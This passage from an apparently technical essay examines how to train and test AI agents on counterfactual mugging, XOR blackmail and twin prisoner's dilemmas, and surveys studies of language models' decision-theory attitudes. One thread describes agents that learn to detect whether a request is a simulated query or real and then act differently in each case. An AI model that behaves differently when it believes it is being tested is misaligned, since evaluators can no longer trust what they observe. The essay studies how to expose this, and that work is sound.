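Using the same digit in every episode doesn't work either. If the digit is even, the agent receives only real requests and learns to refuse. If it is odd, only the copy receives the request, and with logged queries the agent learns to pay. Paying was the better policy when averaged over both outcomes, but each of these training runs contains only one. The average comes from choosing digits at random, so the version with many digits is an ordinary coin toss with an added cue.

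Mathematical coins also make it harder to define an updateless agent. The ex ante optimal policy is the one judged best before any observation arrives, but an agent can work out a digit of π without observing anything. If the agent could have calculated the digit before the game began, it is unclear whether it should judge policies from before or after the calculation. Paying is worth $4,950 when judged before the calculation, but −$100 when judged after the calculation has given an even digit. A developer can avoid the problem by using a physical source of randomness.

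### A curriculum

A developer can remove only the cues they have noticed. It is more reliable to vary the problem so that agents with different reasons for paying act differently.

In one variant, Omega still asks for $100 on heads but gives only $50 on tails. Paying has an expected value of ½(−100) + ½(50) = −25 dollars, so refusing is best ex ante. This exposes an agent that has only learned to hand over money whenever Omega asks. That habit loses no reward in training if the prize is always $10,000.

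**A prize that doesn't depend on the copy's answer.** The environment runs the copy as usual, then discards its answer and tosses a second coin to decide whether to give the $10,000. Paying costs $50 per episode on average and gains nothing. An agent that pays here is responding to how the problem looks rather than to its rules.

If the developer suspects that the agent relies on some feature of the query, such as a missing time stamp, they can give the real request the same feature. An agent that was using this feature to pay only in queries will then pay in reality too.

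If Omega predicts the agent's response by analysing its weights mathematically, without running a copy of the agent, then an agent that pays only because it might be that copy will refuse.

**The agent is credibly told that it is real.** The real request carries a mark identifying it as real, and Omega never runs a copy of the agent on a marked request, so the agent can trust the mark. The developer should test one version in which Omega predicts the agent's response to the marked request and another in which Omega predicts only its response to an unmarked request, because an updateless agent pays only in the first version.

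**XOR blackmail.** An agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the agent, may send a letter demanding $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. (XOR is the logical operation "one or the other but not both".)

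A policy of paying brings a letter whenever there are no termites, so it costs

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}990$$

dollars on average. A policy of refusing brings a letter only when there are termites, and costs $10,000. Refusing is better, because neither policy affects the termites. An EDT agent that has received the letter nevertheless pays. For this agent, paying would be excellent news, since it would mean that the house is sound, while refusing would mean a loss of $1,000,000. MacDermott and colleagues mention XOR blackmail as an uncontroversial problem on which EDT parts ways with an updateful version of functional decision theory.

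The table shows what five kinds of agent do when they face the real request or open the real letter. The EDT agent is certain that it is real. All the agents know the rules except the last two, which follow fixed habits. The query-detector pays when it sees its cue and refuses otherwise. Only queries contain the cue, except in the row that adds it to the real request. The other agents can't see the cue.

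| Problem | Updateless | Self-locating CDT | EDT | Query-detector | Habitual payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 prize | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| $50 prize | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Prize ignores the query | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Cue in both places | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Predictor reads the weights | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
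| Told it is real, prediction covers marked request | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| Told it is real, prediction covers only unmarked request | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

No single problem distinguishes the updateless agent from all the others, but no other agent in the table makes the same choices across every problem. The two problems where it pays and the self-locating agent refuses are the hardest to build, because they need a predictor that is accurate without running the agent. The other problems could be built with a copy of the agent and some editing of the messages.

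The EDT column would change if the agent considered that it might be the copy. In XOR blackmail, for example, the copy reads the letter in every episode, whether or not the blackmailer later sends it. With halfing beliefs, the agent would put the probability of termites at 1% whether it paid or refused. It would expect to lose $10,990 by paying and $10,000 by refusing, so it would refuse. With thirding beliefs, it would still pay, because it would expect to lose about $6,000 by paying and $19,800 by refusing.

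### Training on the curriculum, or testing with it

An agent trained on all eight problems may learn eight separate answers. It would then match the updateless column without being updateless, so the developer has to keep some of the problems for testing. The two in which the predictor doesn't run the agent are good candidates, because paying in them is the only behaviour that distinguishes an updateless agent from one that thinks it may be the predictor's copy.

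Varying the numbers also helps. If the coin lands heads with probability *h* and the prize is *M* dollars, paying is ex ante best when

$$(1-h)\,M > 100\,h.$$

With a $10,000 prize, an agent should pay when the probability of heads is 99%, because paying gains it $1 on average. At 99.5% it should refuse, because paying would lose it $49.50 on average. An agent that chooses correctly for combinations of prize and probability that it never saw in training is probably weighing the two outcomes rather than recalling an answer. It could still be a causal agent with self-locating beliefs, since such an agent uses the same threshold.

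An agent that always pays earns an average of $4,950 per episode in the original game but loses only $25 with the $50 prize. If a training program mixes the two, random variation from the $10,000 prize will hide the small loss for a long time. Rescaling the rewards within each problem would fix this without changing which answer is best. The agent also has to be told the prize and the rules, so the curriculum needs an agent that can use a description. A network that receives only "heads" can't respond differently to different prizes.

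In XOR blackmail, a learner that credits only real actions can be misled if the copy and the real agent make the same random draws. If the copy makes its own draws, paying after a letter costs $1,000 and doesn't affect the chance of termites, so even this learner will learn to refuse. If they make the same draws, as semi-deterministic agents do, the house never has termites when the agent pays after a letter and always has them when it refuses. In the training record, which leaves out the episodes in which refusing prevented a letter, paying then costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. The learner will therefore learn to pay, which is the EDT answer, though nothing in its update rule refers to evidence.

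### Is the network updateless, or only the process that chose it?

Suppose a developer trains many networks on counterfactual mugging and keeps the one with the highest average reward. This selection process is updateless in the sense that it compares whole policies across both heads and tails episodes, and doesn't revise the comparison when a particular coin lands heads.

Training may select a network that does no such reasoning. A table with one entry, "heads: pay", earns $4,950 per episode, the most possible for a network that can't tell the query from the real request. It contains no probabilities, no record of the $10,000 and no comparison between policies. By a purely behavioural definition, it is updateless on this one problem, because it does what the ex ante optimal policy prescribes. But the tails branch only explains why training produced the table, and plays no part in what the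 table does when it receives the input "heads".

The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* is a useful contrast, because the comparison between policies takes place inside the agent, each time it acts. If someone lowered the predictor's accuracy in its model of Newcomb's problem from 0.9 to 0.5, it would switch from one box to two immediately. A one-entry table would need to be trained again. (None of its published tests is a problem like counterfactual mugging, where an observation makes the ex ante optimal action costly.)

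An updateless selection process does not have to select an updateless agent. Two networks that behave identically in training can behave differently once the prize drops to $50, and the selection process could not distinguish them. It may have picked a lookup table, an expected-value calculator, or a causal reasoner that thinks it might be the copy. With a leaked cue, the same process would pick a query-detector.

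MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT is probably adequate for analysing the incentives of machine learning systems. Their claim is about which policies training favours, so it can be true regardless of what the trained network computes. To find out what the network computes, researchers have to test it on a changed problem without retraining it, or find the calculation in its weights.

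Some cases are intermediate. A language model might reason in text that it should choose the policy with the best average, and then pay because of that reasoning. The comparison then takes place during the episode, as in the infra-Bayesian agent. If the model would have paid without that reasoning, it is closer to the table. Editing the reasoning before the model answers, for example by changing the prize it has written down, would help distinguish the two.

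### What language models do

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on counterfactual queries. The closest is the post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, the second player is a copy of the first, so EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends defecting. The post describes how the stated views of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, changed after reinforcement learning in environments resembling this game.

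The test was the attitudes section of DTBench, a collection of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The answer to each of the section's 130 questions can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers had moved from EDT only to CDT only, and 2 had moved the other way. So training a model on how to act can change what it says about decision theory in general. The direction of the change is unsurprising if the program credited each copy only with the reward for its own move, since defecting always earns more against a fixed opponent.

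No experiment on the twin dilemma, including this one, can show whether a model is updateless. MacDermott and colleagues point out that updatelessness makes no difference in games where each player makes one choice without observing anything first. Cooperating with a twin distinguishes EDT from CDT but doesn't show what a model would do after seeing heads.

The most detailed recent study of behaviour, rather than stated views, has the same limit. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They sampled each decision ten times and did no training. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at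 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

Each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. When only one player defected, the defector got 3 and the other got 0. If similarity *s* is the chance that the other player copies one's choice, and the other player otherwise defects, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperation should begin at 50% similarity. Several models wrote out this calculation. Gemini 3 Flash switched to cooperating more sharply when it had more room to reason, as expected if the calculation was driving its choice.

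Other results suggest that models were responding to the word "similar". In controls run by Kundu and colleagues, the similarity score compared two sequences of coin tosses or die rolls unrelated to the models, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still responded to it. Three models cooperated at a substantial rate when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When the same information was presented as a difference instead of a similarity, Gemma 4 cooperated only if the difference was 0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped cooperating altogether. A prize that ignores the query is meant to catch this failure, which occurred here without any training on the game.

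Two models didn't fit the pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every similarity level, and in one answer at 100% it argued that defecting was better whichever move the other player made and that both players would therefore defect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in seven of ten samples, and never above that. Kundu and colleagues found samples at 80% where it calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4, and others where it reasoned that two identical players would both see that defecting was dominant. Since Haiku gives both arguments in different samples, it has no settled decision theory that a test could identify.

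Questions about attitudes outnumber tests of behaviour but have similar problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes models' accuracy on DTBench's 407 capability questions, which ask what a given theory recommends. Random guessing scores 40%. The attitude questions don't count towards accuracy because they have no objectively correct answers. Kundu and colleagues note that Anthropic, when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7, found that more capable models tend to have attitudes more favourable to EDT.

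A model can favour EDT's answers partly because it often can't work out what CDT recommends. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on how language models behave in Newcomb-like problems, collected 5,760 answers to systematically varied questions. On average, 84% of the attitudes favoured EDT, but the models were right about what EDT recommends 93.8% of the time and about what CDT recommends only 48.7% of the time. The forum post *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* offers another explanation, that human raters may have rewarded one-boxing during training because it sounds thoughtful and cooperative.

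When asked which decision theory they prefer, models tend to name one that pays in counterfactual mugging. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 samples out of 100. Both models were presumably trained on a lot of text about that theory, so their answers may reflect that text more than what they would do. DTBench can't settle this because most of its questions don't distinguish EDT from functional or updateless decision theory.

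Emery Cooper gives an example of an attitude question that measures the wrong thing. A programmer asks an AI assistant whether a machine learning program will behave as she wants, and the assistant notices that the program will produce an agent that follows CDT more than EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. That counts as a CDT answer, although someone who favours EDT could easily give the same one.
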